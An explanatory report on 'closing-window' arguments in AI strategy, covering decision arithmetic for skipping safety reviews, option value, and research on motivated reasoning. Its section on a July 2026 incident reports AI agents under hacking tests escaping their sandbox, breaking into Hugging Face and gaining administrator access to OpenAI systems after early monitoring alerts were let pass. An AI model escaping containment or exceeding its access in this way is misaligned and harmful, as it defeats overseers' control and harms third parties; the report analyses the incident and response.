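# Urgency and motivated reasoning in arguments about AI strategy

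## What a closing-window argument claims

In debates about how to develop artificial intelligence, or whether to develop it at all, people often argue that somebody must take an action soon because it will later be impossible, useless or much harder. They say this justifies something they would otherwise advise against. This report calls such an argument a closing-window argument, and the action it supports the favoured action. Company executives have used closing-window arguments to defend racing their rivals, and critics of those companies have used them to call for a halt to the whole industry. The deadline is sometimes real, but sometimes the speaker already wanted the favoured action and found the deadline afterwards.

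Suppose the head of an AI laboratory has promised that outside experts will spend two months testing each new model for dangerous abilities before release. When a new model is ready, the head tells the board that the laboratory must skip the review this time because its main rival is only six months behind. The pressure is realistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the hazards of advanced AI, describes companies that respond to a competitor's breakthrough by rushing out their own releases, often cutting planned safety evaluations short.

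### The five premises

The head has given the board one fact and one conclusion. It takes five premises to get from the fact to the conclusion, and any closing-window argument needs some version of all five.

1. There is a deadline. The rival will draw level in about six months, and something important changes when it does.
2. The loss is permanent. Whatever the laboratory loses when the rival overtakes it, the laboratory can't win back.
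3. The favoured action would work in time. Releasing two months earlier would keep the laboratory ahead, or ahead for long enough.
4. No milder action would do. A shorter review, or one that runs alongside a limited release, wouldn't save enough time.
5. What the laboratory skips costs less than the loss it avoids. The harm that the review might have caught matters less than the harm of losing the lead.

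The deadline is usually the premise that the speaker states and the listeners dispute, but "six months" is vague unless the speaker says what will happen by then. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several things people have in mind when they talk about how soon AI will change everything: the time until a system with particular abilities exists, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. The rival in the example might match the laboratory's test scores in six months but need another year to build a product that anyone prefers.

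Permanence is harder to establish than the head's tone suggests, because companies lose leads and regain them. If the head only means market share, the second premise is weak, and the argument has to rest on some other, much larger loss.

Whether the favoured action would work depends on how the rival is catching up. Speed may help against a rival that does its own research, but it may help very little against one that copies. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models, so a competitor with such a state's help could close a gap of almost any size. In that case, better security would protect the lead more than an early release would.

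A speaker doesn't have to be certain of any of these premises. But the argument needs all of them to be true, and moderate confidence in each gives less confidence in the whole set than people expect. A listener who gives each of the first four an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all four together about 41 per cent. They probably aren't independent, so the figure is only a rough guide. The lower the joint probability, the less must be lost by skipping the step for the last premise to hold. A two-month review also leaves four months of a six-month lead, which may be enough, depending on what the lead is for.

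### Why AI invites such arguments

Most industries have rival companies and release dates, but no one claims that the future of the world depends on them. The stakes are larger in arguments about AI because of three ideas: very capable AI may arrive soon, it may then improve very fast, and whoever has it first may be able to dominate everyone else.

The capability in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, but definitions vary. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define it as AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had earlier used a stricter standard, which covered all cognitive domains and required the ability to pursue complex goals autonomously over long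 periods. A system could meet the looser standard well before the stricter one, and Rendall and colleagues note that a few authors think AGI already exists. The deadline in a claim like "AGI by 2028" is therefore unclear unless the writer says which definition they are using.

Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AGI or a comparable capability exists. They vary widely and change over time. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047; many people now expect AGI within a decade. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that publishes its models and revisions, shows how much careful forecasters' estimates can change in a single year. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By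 the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for a similar milestone (the date he thinks is as likely to be too early as too late) from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported very little change. Then METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI was helping the company Anthropic make progress at nearly twice its historical rate. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, moved his median for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027.

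Uncertainty on this scale doesn't refute a deadline, but it does let a speaker choose one. Someone who wants to hurry can cite a respectable source for 2027, and someone who wants to wait can cite one for 2047. Mowshowitz advises distrusting any plan that fails if AI transforms itself in 2027, or that has no fallback if the year passes without that happening.

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability in days to months rather than years. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, producing better systems that do the research faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines a closely related possibility, an "intelligence explosion" that would compress years of advances into months or less. Much depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates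 if *r* is above 1, because the automated workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and fades if *r* is below 1. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed at those levels after AI had taken over all of the research, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

Other bottlenecks may well appear. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on one of them, the computing power needed for experiments, as mixed. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) finds mathematically that the most explosive kind of growth is harder to reach than recent economic modelling implied. A fast takeoff is therefore possible, though serious people disagree about it, and the possibility matters a great deal to a closing-window argument because it changes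 how much a lead is worth. A six-month lead at today's pace amounts to six months of progress, but if the leader spends those six months moving ten times as fast, the lead amounts to progress that would now take five years.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overrule all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014 and defined it by the ability to achieve complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, adds that what counts as decisive depends on the circumstances, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Chan and colleagues think that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more doubtful, arguing that very advanced AI might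 dominate a competitor who has today's AI but not one who is a single step behind. The leader would therefore need to be far ahead of the next competitor. Fear of a rival gaining such an advantage can do damage even if the doubters are right. Rendall and colleagues observe that states worried about losing their nuclear deterrent might be quick to strike in a crisis, whether or not the worry had any basis.

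A rival's decisive strategic advantage would be the permanent loss missing from the laboratory head's argument. If the rival's victory would let a hostile government dictate terms to everyone, the six months would no longer be a commercial matter, and giving up a two-month review would seem a very small sacrifice.

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the national version of this reasoning, which they call AGI Racing, rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors don't confers a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is racing for it, or probably will. These assumptions cover the deadline and the permanence of the loss fairly thoroughly, but they barely address whether a milder response would be enough or what harm the race itself would do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum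 grant all four for the sake of argument and still reject racing, arguing that it would raise catastrophic risks for the winner as well as the loser and that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits. One could find them too optimistic about cooperation, but defending racing against them requires arguments about cooperation and catastrophe, since they have already granted that the deadline is near.

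Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, complains that debate rarely gets that far. He separates four theses that people usually treat as one: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage, that the United States could build such AI soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying to do so is its best bet even after rivals react. Debaters tend to discuss the last and leave the rest as background. He also raises the possibility that an American crash programme could provoke the Chinese one it was supposed to answer. Similarly, if the rival laboratory hears that the leader has dropped its review, it may drop its own, in which case the favoured action has shortened the deadline from six months to four.

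People who aren't calling for speed also make closing-window arguments. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He is worried about humanity permanently losing control of AI, whichever country built it. Lifland concludes from his 2027 forecast that an industry-wide pause is urgent. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a milder case for preparing now for problems that can't always be left to later AI systems. People can argue for a race, a pause or preparation from much the same timeline. Choosing between them requires judging which would work, whether something less drastic would be enough,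 and what downsides each would have.

### How a false deadline arises

Suppose the rival is really two years behind. The head's claim is false, and it could have come about in three ways.

It may be an honest error. Perhaps the laboratory's analysts compared test scores in good faith, but the rival had tuned its model to the tests, so the gap looked smaller than it was. Forecasters regularly make honest errors in both directions. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a forecast of the longest software task that AI would complete about half the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median guess was 24 hours, already above what the long-run trend implied, but the author came to think it was too low. Honest errors can also fall mostly in one direction without anyone being biased. People who come to run AI laboratories are likely to have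 already believed that the technology was close and worth hurrying for, so a board that consults only them hears an unrepresentative sample of sincere opinions.

The second possibility is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way shaped by the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. In this version, the head has three estimates of the gap, of six months, one year and two years, and has wanted an early release since the spring. The head asks hard questions about the two longer estimates and none about the shortest. Each question is reasonable on its own. Psychologists have studied this uneven scrutiny in experiments. It is hard to catch because it feels like ordinary care to the person doing it.

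Or the head may be deceiving the board. In that case, the head believes the two-year estimate but says six months because the board would otherwise refuse the request.

A fourth head's rival really is six months behind. All four heads say the same words, possibly with the same conviction. Good evidence of a two-year gap would reveal the differences among the three whose claim is false. The honestly mistaken head would change the plan, the motivated one would find a flaw in the evidence or another reason why the review can't go ahead, and the deceiver would already know about the gap. A board can therefore use better data to correct an honest error, but it does little about motivated reasoning or deception.

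The categories are less tidy in practice than in the example. A motivated estimate becomes an honest error once an assistant copies it into a briefing and somebody else relies on it. A person who repeats a convenient falsehood long enough may come to believe it. A motivated reasoner can also be right. The head accepted the shortest estimate with little scrutiny, but that estimate may have been correct.

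### Two questions to keep apart

People often confuse the question of whether the window is closing with the question of whether the person who says so is reasoning well. The evidence for each is mostly different. The size of a rival's gap depends on the rival's chips, staff and models, while the quality of the person's reasoning depends on which estimates they read and how they treated the unwelcome ones.

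*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critique of the US-China race narrative that makes two claims. The first is that many prominent promoters of the narrative stand to gain directly from it, through investments and looser regulation. That is a good reason to check their reasoning, but it isn't evidence about what Chinese laboratories are doing. The second is that the strong version of the narrative doesn't match how people in China frame or develop AI. Only the second claim bears on whether there is a race to lose, and it is equally relevant whether or not the promoters stand to gain.

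It helps somewhat to check whether people who don't share the speaker's interest agree. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* advises skepticism about company insiders' predictions, because companies gain from hype, but notes that the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also expect superintelligence in as little as five years. Their agreement makes it less likely that commercial hype explains the whole forecast. But both have publicly warned about the dangers of AI, and people can become as attached to a warning as to a product. The institute also has a stake, since it campaigns for tighter control of powerful AI, so there is reason to check campaigners' claims as well as executives'.

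Trust causes the same confusion as suspicion. A board that has known the laboratory head for years and is sure the head is sincere can rule out deception, but it still doesn't know how far behind the rival is.

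## When a deadline justifies skipping a step

Suppose the board investigates and confirms the laboratory head's claim that the rival is six months behind. The board still has to decide whether to skip the review, and the case for skipping it can be strong. A doctor who suspects sepsis may start antibiotics before the blood tests come back, because the patient could die during the wait. Delay is a drawback whenever the opportunity might disappear in the meantime, and people who defend a review often overlook this when they count the harm it might prevent.

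### Weighing the delay against the review

A simple version of the decision needs four quantities:

- *q*, the added chance that the window closes because of the delay
- *L*, the loss if it does
- *r*, the chance that the review catches a serious flaw (unrelated to the *r* for research returns in the previous section)
- *H*, the harm that catching the flaw avoids

Skipping the review makes sense only if *qL* is greater than *rH*.

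Suppose a review takes 30 days and the window is equally likely to close on any day of the next two years. If *L* and *H* are both 100, in the same unit, and *r* is 10 per cent, then *q* is 30 out of 730, or about 4 per cent. The delay loses about 4 on average and the review saves 10, so the laboratory should keep the review. A shorter window is more likely to close during the review. With a six-month window, *q* would be about 16 per cent. The average loss from delay equals the saving from the review when the window is 300 days long, and exceeds it when the window is shorter.

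These results depend heavily on the ratio of *L* to *H*. If *L* is 1,000 and *H* is still 100, the same 4 per cent chance gives an expected loss of about 41, and the review isn't worth its 30 days even with two years to go. The best argument for urgency is that a small chance of losing something enormous can outweigh a fairly large chance of preventing something merely bad. The original rationale for the Manhattan Project, that Germany might build an atomic bomb first, was of this kind. But a serious flaw in a very capable AI system could also do enormous harm. If *H* rises to 1,000 too, the review becomes worthwhile again, so anyone who includes the future of the world in *L* needs a reason to leave it out of *H*.

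### When sensible checks add up

Suppose that ten departments each want a 30-day review, and the reviews run one after another. Together the reviews take 300 days and raise *q* to about 41 per cent. Each department can compare 4 with 10 for its own review and conclude that the review should stay.

They could all be right if each review looked for a different flaw and each flaw would do its own 100 of harm. The ten reviews together would then prevent 100 of harm on average, at a cost of 41. But reviews of the same product tend to overlap. Suppose the product has a 30 per cent chance of containing one serious flaw, and each review has a one-in-three chance of catching the flaw if it's there. The first review still has a 10 per cent chance of success, but each later review helps only if the earlier ones missed the flaw, so each adds less than the one before.

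| Reviews in a row | Days | Average loss from delay | Average harm avoided | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4.1 | 10.0 | +5.9 |
| 3 | 90 | 12.3 | 21.1 | +8.8 |
| 6 | 180 | 24.7 | 27.4 | +2.7 |
| 10 | 300 | 41.1 | 29.5 | −11.6 |

Three reviews are best here. The fourth avoids about 3 in harm but causes a loss of 4, and doing all ten one after another is worse than doing none. So a critic who calls the whole process dangerously slow may be right, even though every department can defend its own part of it. But that doesn't justify skipping all ten, because the laboratory could keep the best three, or run all ten at once, which would take 30 days and bring *q* back down to 4 per cent.

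### What the comparison assumes

The comparison covers only a full review and no review. Suppose the window is 250 days long and a ten-day review would catch half as many flaws as the 30-day one. The full review loses 12 and saves 10, so skipping it is better. But the short review loses 4 and saves 5, so it is better than both the full review and no review. *qL* therefore has to exceed *rH* for skipping to make sense, but that alone doesn't justify skipping.

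*L* should be discounted if the favoured action might fail even when the laboratory takes it in time. If an early release has only a one in four chance of securing what the window offers, an *L* of 100 should count as 25. Similarly, the review has to be able to change the decision. If the laboratory would release the model whatever the testers found, the review saves nothing and any delay is wasted.

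The gains and losses may also fall on different people. The laboratory gets much of the benefit of its lead, while its users and the public bear much of the harm from a missed flaw. A laboratory head who counts only the laboratory's share of *H* can calculate correctly and still skip reviews that everyone else would want to keep.

The example also spreads the risk evenly over two years. If the window instead closes on a known date, a delay does no harm unless it pushes the action past that date, in which case the opportunity is lost. With 60 days left, a 30-day review does no harm as long as the favoured action fits into the other 30. With 20 days left, *q* is 100 per cent and the review is worth keeping only if *rH* is greater than *L*. The laboratory head's "six months" could therefore support opposite decisions. A two-month review fits comfortably if the deadline is a specific event six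 months away, but it takes up a third of the window if the rival could draw level on any day before then.

Finally, *H* depends on whether the laboratory can undo the action. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it when users report a flaw, so the review only prevents the harm that would occur before the withdrawal. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, it can't get them back. *L* also depends on reversibility, since the loss is smaller if the window might reopen next year. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post on when to keep one's options open, argues that reversibility is a matter of degree: effects may fade by themselves, or people may be able to reverse them with effort.

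### The value of waiting

Economists have studied irreversible choices of this kind since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs lowers its net benefits in some important cases, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the project somewhat. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year.

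Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the argument simply. A planner can develop a piece of land now, or leave it alone and decide again in a second period. Development is permanent. The planner doesn't yet know what the land will be worth developed or undeveloped, but will find out at the start of the second period.

Suppose developed land will be worth 100 in the second period, while preserved land will be worth either 160 or 20, with equal probability. Preserved land is worth 90 on average, so a planner who only compares averages will develop now. A planner who waits can preserve the land if it turns out to be worth 160 and develop it for 100 otherwise, which averages 130. Waiting therefore yields 30 more on average in the second period, so developing at once makes sense only if it earns over 30 more than preservation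 in the first.

In general, if *P* and *D* are the second-period values of preserved and developed land, and E means the average over what might happen, the value of waiting is

E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*]).

The value of being able to choose after learning the facts can't be negative, because someone who can do so does at least as well on average as someone who has to choose beforehand. Fisher shows that this holds even for a planner who isn't cautious and cares only about average returns, and that this value is formally the same as the value investors place on being able to postpone an investment.

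The result has conditions that are important for closing-window arguments. One is that the planner must learn something by waiting. Fisher and the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* both note that delay otherwise gains nothing. "Let's wait until we know more" is therefore a weak reply to urgency unless somebody is doing the work that would tell us more. A 30-day review at least has testers to do that work and a date when it ends.

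The planner must also still be able to develop the land later, which people who make closing-window arguments deny. Suppose the permit to develop has a chance *q* of expiring while the planner waits, which would leave only preservation, worth 90 on average. Waiting is then worth 130 − 40*q*, against 100 for developing now. Leaving first-period returns aside, waiting is still better unless the permit is more than 75 per cent likely to expire. With other numbers the threshold could be far lower. If acting and waiting could both have permanent effects, irreversibility doesn't favour either until somebody estimates how large those effects are, even though it is often cited as a reason for caution.

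Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) advises investors to commit to an irreversible project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Comparing *qL* with *rH* is a crude version of this rule, in which the review provides the information.

### Salamon's two principles

The arithmetic covers a single review, but people who believe AI is an emergency often change much more than that. Anna Salamon, who had worked on AI risk since the late 2000s, wrote about people who had put parts of their normal lives on hold because of it. Her *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022) proposes two principles for deciding how much normal functioning to suspend.

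First, whether skipping a step is justified depends on the emergency's time-scale. People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, running up debts or calling in favours, which she describes as borrowing from the future. Skipping a night's sleep may help someone who has five hours to deal with a problem, but someone who has a year will probably get more done by sleeping normally tonight.

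Whether a deadline justifies skipping a step also depends on how well a person knows what would fix the problem. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows exactly what they need, and may sensibly work long hours at a job that leaves them too tired to think. But a person who doesn't know how to solve an equally serious problem should mostly protect their general abilities, because they can't yet tell which ones they will need.

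Both principles apply to laboratories as well as to people. A laboratory that skips one review in a bad week takes one risk. If it treats a race lasting several years as the emergency, it may skip ten reviews on ten different models. If each review would have had an independent 10 per cent chance of catching a serious flaw, the chance that at least one such flaw is missed is 65 per cent. The second principle repeats the discount on *L*, since a rushed attempt is worth less the less anyone knows about what would work. A skipped review puts other people at risk, whereas people who skip sleep mostly harm themselves.

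Salamon concluded that people worried about AI should mostly build long-term abilities useful in many situations, such as scientific knowledge, honesty and practice at working in groups. She thought AI might well kill everyone, and wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period were two years away or more than thirty. She based her conclusion less on the dates than on her view that nobody had an accurate understanding of how to make AI safe. She still wanted people to do the obvious safety research if they could do it without burning out.

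The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. In a reply, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that a high rate of burnout might be optimal, though he was very unconfident about this. He thought some people were good enough to hire if they worked obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they worked 35. Such a person's best bet could be to try the longer week and give up for good if it proved unsustainable, especially if many more people were going to join the field later and make each person's work less valuable. The expected growth of the field is a reasonable closing-window argument for working that hard now.

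Salamon replied that she would agree if the only thing that mattered were a single engineering project with a year or two to run. She thought the real work needed people who could notice subtle mistakes and change direction, and that exhausted people were worse at this. She also recalled telling herself in 2009 that she only had to work hard for about five years, perhaps ten, because by then she would be a negligible part of the effort. Thirteen years later she still thought her contribution mattered. One person's mistaken forecast doesn't refute Shlegeris, but it shows how someone can end up working at a short-term pace for much longer than they planned.

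Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, loved the post but thought it was trying to push readers' attitudes in one direction. He objected to treating AGI and daily life as "two different magisteria", as though preventing a catastrophe competed with ordinary goals. Parents who save for their children's education, for example, also have a reason to care whether AI kills those children. He added that many people probably need something close to the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could do harder things without breaking down. He later acknowledged that he might have been reacting to a larger class of posts. His point limits how widely the advice applies but doesn't settle whether a particular sacrifice would help.

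The most damaging objection to the second principle may have come from the commenter steven0461, who asked how an hour spent on Egyptology or repairing motorcycles would do more good than another hour spent thinking about AI risk. Another commenter, TekhneMakre, argued that people who have little time and no idea what to do may need to get better at philosophy, since it could reveal new options. On that view, not knowing what to do is a reason to work urgently on finding out. Salamon offered little evidence that leisure was more productive. When a reader asked how common the damage was, she said she could easily name five people who had told her unprompted that they had lost their serious hobbies because of worrying about AI, and she guessed there were about twenty more. Another commenter suggested that some of them might have burned out in any line of work. Salamon's principles seem sound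 as a way of thinking about emergencies, but how many hours a safety researcher should work is still an open question.

### A case of well-founded haste

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's response is a good example of urgency that meets both of Salamon's conditions.

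According to OpenAI's own account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. Responders stopped the active tests shortly after they began investigating. On 20 July they found evidence linking the agents to the break-in, blocked any further runs of the test and cut off most of the research environment's internet access. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models most responsible, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model.

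The responders were right to act before they knew everything the agents had done. The break-in at Hugging Face had ended on 13 July, but on 19 July agents in other tests had gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own systems, so another day's delay could have done serious harm. Stopping the agents was also a well-understood remedy, since an agent that isn't running can't attack anything. If the alarm had proved false, OpenAI would have lost some days of research. It moved the saved copies of the models into restricted storage and could restart work case by case. In the comparison, *q* and *L* were both high, while the harm that a longer investigation could have prevented was small and mostly recoverable. The longer pauses that AI companies announced later in the year are harder to judge, because their end points and benefits were less clear.

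OpenAI had passed up an earlier chance to stop. On 27 June, the monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of test, and the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents carried on until they overloaded an internal service on 4 July. Stopping them in June might not have prevented the break-in, because they later escaped through a different, previously unknown vulnerability. But it would have sacrificed little, and OpenAI now accepts that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

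## How preferences and time pressure affect judgement: the experiments

Whether to skip a review depends on four estimates, and a person who wants to skip it can justify doing so by changing each one slightly. In the earlier example of a 30-day review, the delay loses about 4 on average and the review saves 10. Suppose the laboratory head raises the chance of the window closing from 4 per cent to 6 and the loss if it closes from 100 to 130, then lowers the review's chance of catching a flaw from 10 per cent to 8 and the harm avoided from 100 to 90. A board that checked any one of these figures would probably accept it, but together they make the delay lose 7.8 and the review save only 7.2, so the head can recommend skipping the review.

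### Building a case for a welcome conclusion

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a 1990 review of the research by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She distinguishes wanting to be accurate from wanting a particular answer. She argues that people who want a particular answer still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would convince a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion only if they find one.

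The bias comes in when people search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, which they may combine into new theories. Students who want to believe that they will do well may recall more of their successes than their failures, then work out why their personality suits academic life. They don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they could have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. Similarly, the laboratory head might remember two occasions when the rival surprised everyone and forget the launch it postponed.

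Motivated reasoning has limits, because people often accept an unwelcome conclusion when they can't build a plausible case for the one they prefer. If the rival had publicly abandoned its new model, the head would struggle to keep believing in the six-month gap. Motivated reasoning should therefore have the most influence where the evidence leaves many conclusions plausible, as it does when respectable forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to 2047.

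In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how people treat a single piece of evidence. They had students test their own saliva with a paper strip, supposedly for an enzyme deficiency linked to later disease. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The second group waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test. They wanted more evidence before accepting bad news than the first group wanted before accepting good news.

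Kunda describes experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But in Philip Tetlock's experiments, this expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards, just before they gave their judgement, made no difference. So a board that asks the head for reasons only after receiving the estimate may be too late. The head would also be a harder case than the people in these experiments, who had no reason to prefer one answer.

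### When people dislike the remedy

A closing-window argument pairs a problem with a remedy, and a listener's feelings about the remedy may affect whether they believe in the problem. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed that conservative Americans doubt climate science partly because they dislike the policies usually associated with it. Three of their four studies dealt with environmental problems and the fourth with crime.

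In the best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read the same statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, along with a policy for dealing with the warming. Some read about a tax on emissions or another form of government regulation, and others read about a free-market approach such as new green technology. IFLScience reported that 22 per cent of the Republicans who read about regulation agreed that the world would warm at least that much, compared with 55 per cent of those who read about the free-market approach. The Democrats' answers didn't depend on the policy.

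The crime study found the effect among people on the political left. Participants read about violent home break-ins and a proposal to either loosen or tighten gun laws. Supporters of gun control played down how common the break-ins were when the proposal was to loosen gun laws.

These effects are large for a small change in wording, which is one reason to be careful with them. When the study appeared, Duke Today (2014), the news service of the researchers' university, reported that they thought larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture. FORRT's *Past-focused environmental comparisons promote proenvironmental outcomes for conservatives*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a single attempt to replicate a related finding, and it failed. That experiment compared the environment with its past state and didn't vary the remedy, so the failed replication provides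 little direct evidence about solution aversion.

Researchers also disagree about whether the left and the right are equally prone to such bias. *A four-level model of political polarization over science* (2025) describes that dispute and cites a meta-analysis of the more stringent studies, which found liberals and conservatives equally biased about information that contradicts their attitudes.

### When people like the remedy

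People who distrust closing-window arguments usually suspect that the speaker finds the deadline convincing because they want to race or to halt the industry. Campbell and Kay presented their results as aversion, in which people doubt a problem because they dislike its remedy. Someone who dislikes regulation, for example, may doubt that AI is dangerous. Their climate figures don't show whether liking a remedy also makes people more inclined to believe in the problem. The 33-point gap could have arisen because reading about regulation made Republicans less inclined to believe the forecast, or because reading about the free market made them more inclined to believe it. To separate these effects, we would need to know what they thought when no remedy was mentioned.

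In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) took issues on which liberals and conservatives didn't differ and paired each one with a liberal or a conservative solution. In four experiments, the two sides came to disagree about how serious the issue was. The researchers attribute this both to aversion to solutions that conflict with one's politics and to "solution attraction", which means exaggerating a problem when its proposed solution fits one's politics. One experiment suggested that the effect depends partly on believing that one party can gain only at the other's expense.

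This is the most relevant evidence for closing-window arguments, but Kafka and colleagues measured how concerning people found an issue and how much attention they thought it deserved, rather than when they expected something to happen. A person could come to care more about AI without changing their estimate of when AGI will arrive. The podcast Outrage Overload, in *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don’t Talk About*, paraphrases the finding as people insisting that a problem is "urgent and huge" if they love the solution. That is close to what a critic of closing-window arguments would like to know, but the wording is the host's.

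Two of the three researchers also ran the 2014 studies, so the new experiments aren't an independent check. The experiments also concern American party politics, which may be unusual. Lauderdale and Blumenau surveyed people in Britain and the United States for *Polarization over the priority of political problems*, and only the American respondents showed ideological gaps in how severe they thought problems were.

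Even so, solution attraction is a reason to check for motivated reasoning on every side of the AI debate. People who have long wanted more government support for technology may find it easy to believe that China is about to overtake the United States, and people who have long distrusted large technology companies may find it equally easy to believe that those companies are about to lose control of their products.

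### The prior-beliefs objection

Much of the evidence for motivated reasoning can also be explained by people's prior beliefs. According to Kunda, critics in the 1970s argued that people draw self-serving conclusions because those conclusions look more plausible given what they already believe, whether or not they want them to be true. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand revived the argument in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). They pointed out that the usual experiments compare people's reactions to evidence that suits their party with their reactions to evidence that doesn't. Evidence that suits someone's party also tends to fit their prior beliefs, so these experiments can't show whether party loyalty or prior belief caused the reaction.

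Suppose a new report tells the board that the rival is two years behind. Before reading it, one member thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival is close, and another puts the chance at 20 per cent. Neither prefers one answer to the other. Both think there is a 50 per cent chance that the report's method is good, meaning right nine times in ten, and a 50 per cent chance that it is worthless, meaning no better than a coin toss. By the rules of probability, after reading the report the first member should give the method a 34 per cent chance of being good, and the second should give it 60 per cent. The first member will therefore ask harder questions about the report, which looks just like motivated reasoning. But that member should also lower the chance that the rival is close from 80 per cent to 63 per cent, so these rules can't explain an estimate that stays at 80.

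Even when people's beliefs move against the evidence, motivated reasoning isn't necessarily the cause. *Bayes Factor vs. Posterior Predictive Model Assessment* recounts a study by Cook and Lewandowsky in which the same scientific information strengthened liberals' belief in climate change and weakened conservatives'. The conservatives' response makes sense if they thought the information was fraudulent, because they could then take the need for fraud as evidence that the real case was weak. They may have been quite wrong about the fraud, but believing in it could explain their response even if they didn't prefer any particular conclusion.

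The saliva test is open to the same objection. Most students have good reason to think they are healthy, and it is sensible to repeat a test that gives a surprising result. Solution aversion is harder to explain this way, because Republicans were randomly assigned a remedy to read about, so the two groups should have begun with similar beliefs about the climate. But a Republican who sees a forecast next to a carbon tax may guess that the forecast comes from political opponents and therefore trust it less.

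A better test is to assign people an interest at random and see whether it changes their estimates. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues did this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of people the documents from a real accident case, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked both to predict what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants did. The gap was less than half as large when people learned their role only after reading the documents. The pairs then tried to negotiate a settlement, and 28 per cent of those who had known their roles from the start failed, compared with 6 per cent of the others.

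Prior beliefs can't easily explain this, because people were assigned to sides at random and both sides read the same papers. It also fits Tetlock's finding that accountability helps only if people learn of it before they see the evidence. The prior-beliefs objection is a good reason not to infer motivated reasoning from uneven scrutiny alone, but it doesn't show that interests have no effect on people's estimates. For the laboratory head, it would matter whether the head wanted an early release before or after reading the three estimates of the rival's gap.

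### What deadlines do to judgement

A deadline may affect people who don't want any particular answer. Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster, in *Motivated Closing of the Mind* (1996), studied the need for closure, the desire for any definite answer rather than continued uncertainty. In their account, someone with a strong need for closure takes the first answer that seems adequate ("seizing") and then holds on to it ("freezing"). Time pressure strengthens the need, as do noise and tiredness.

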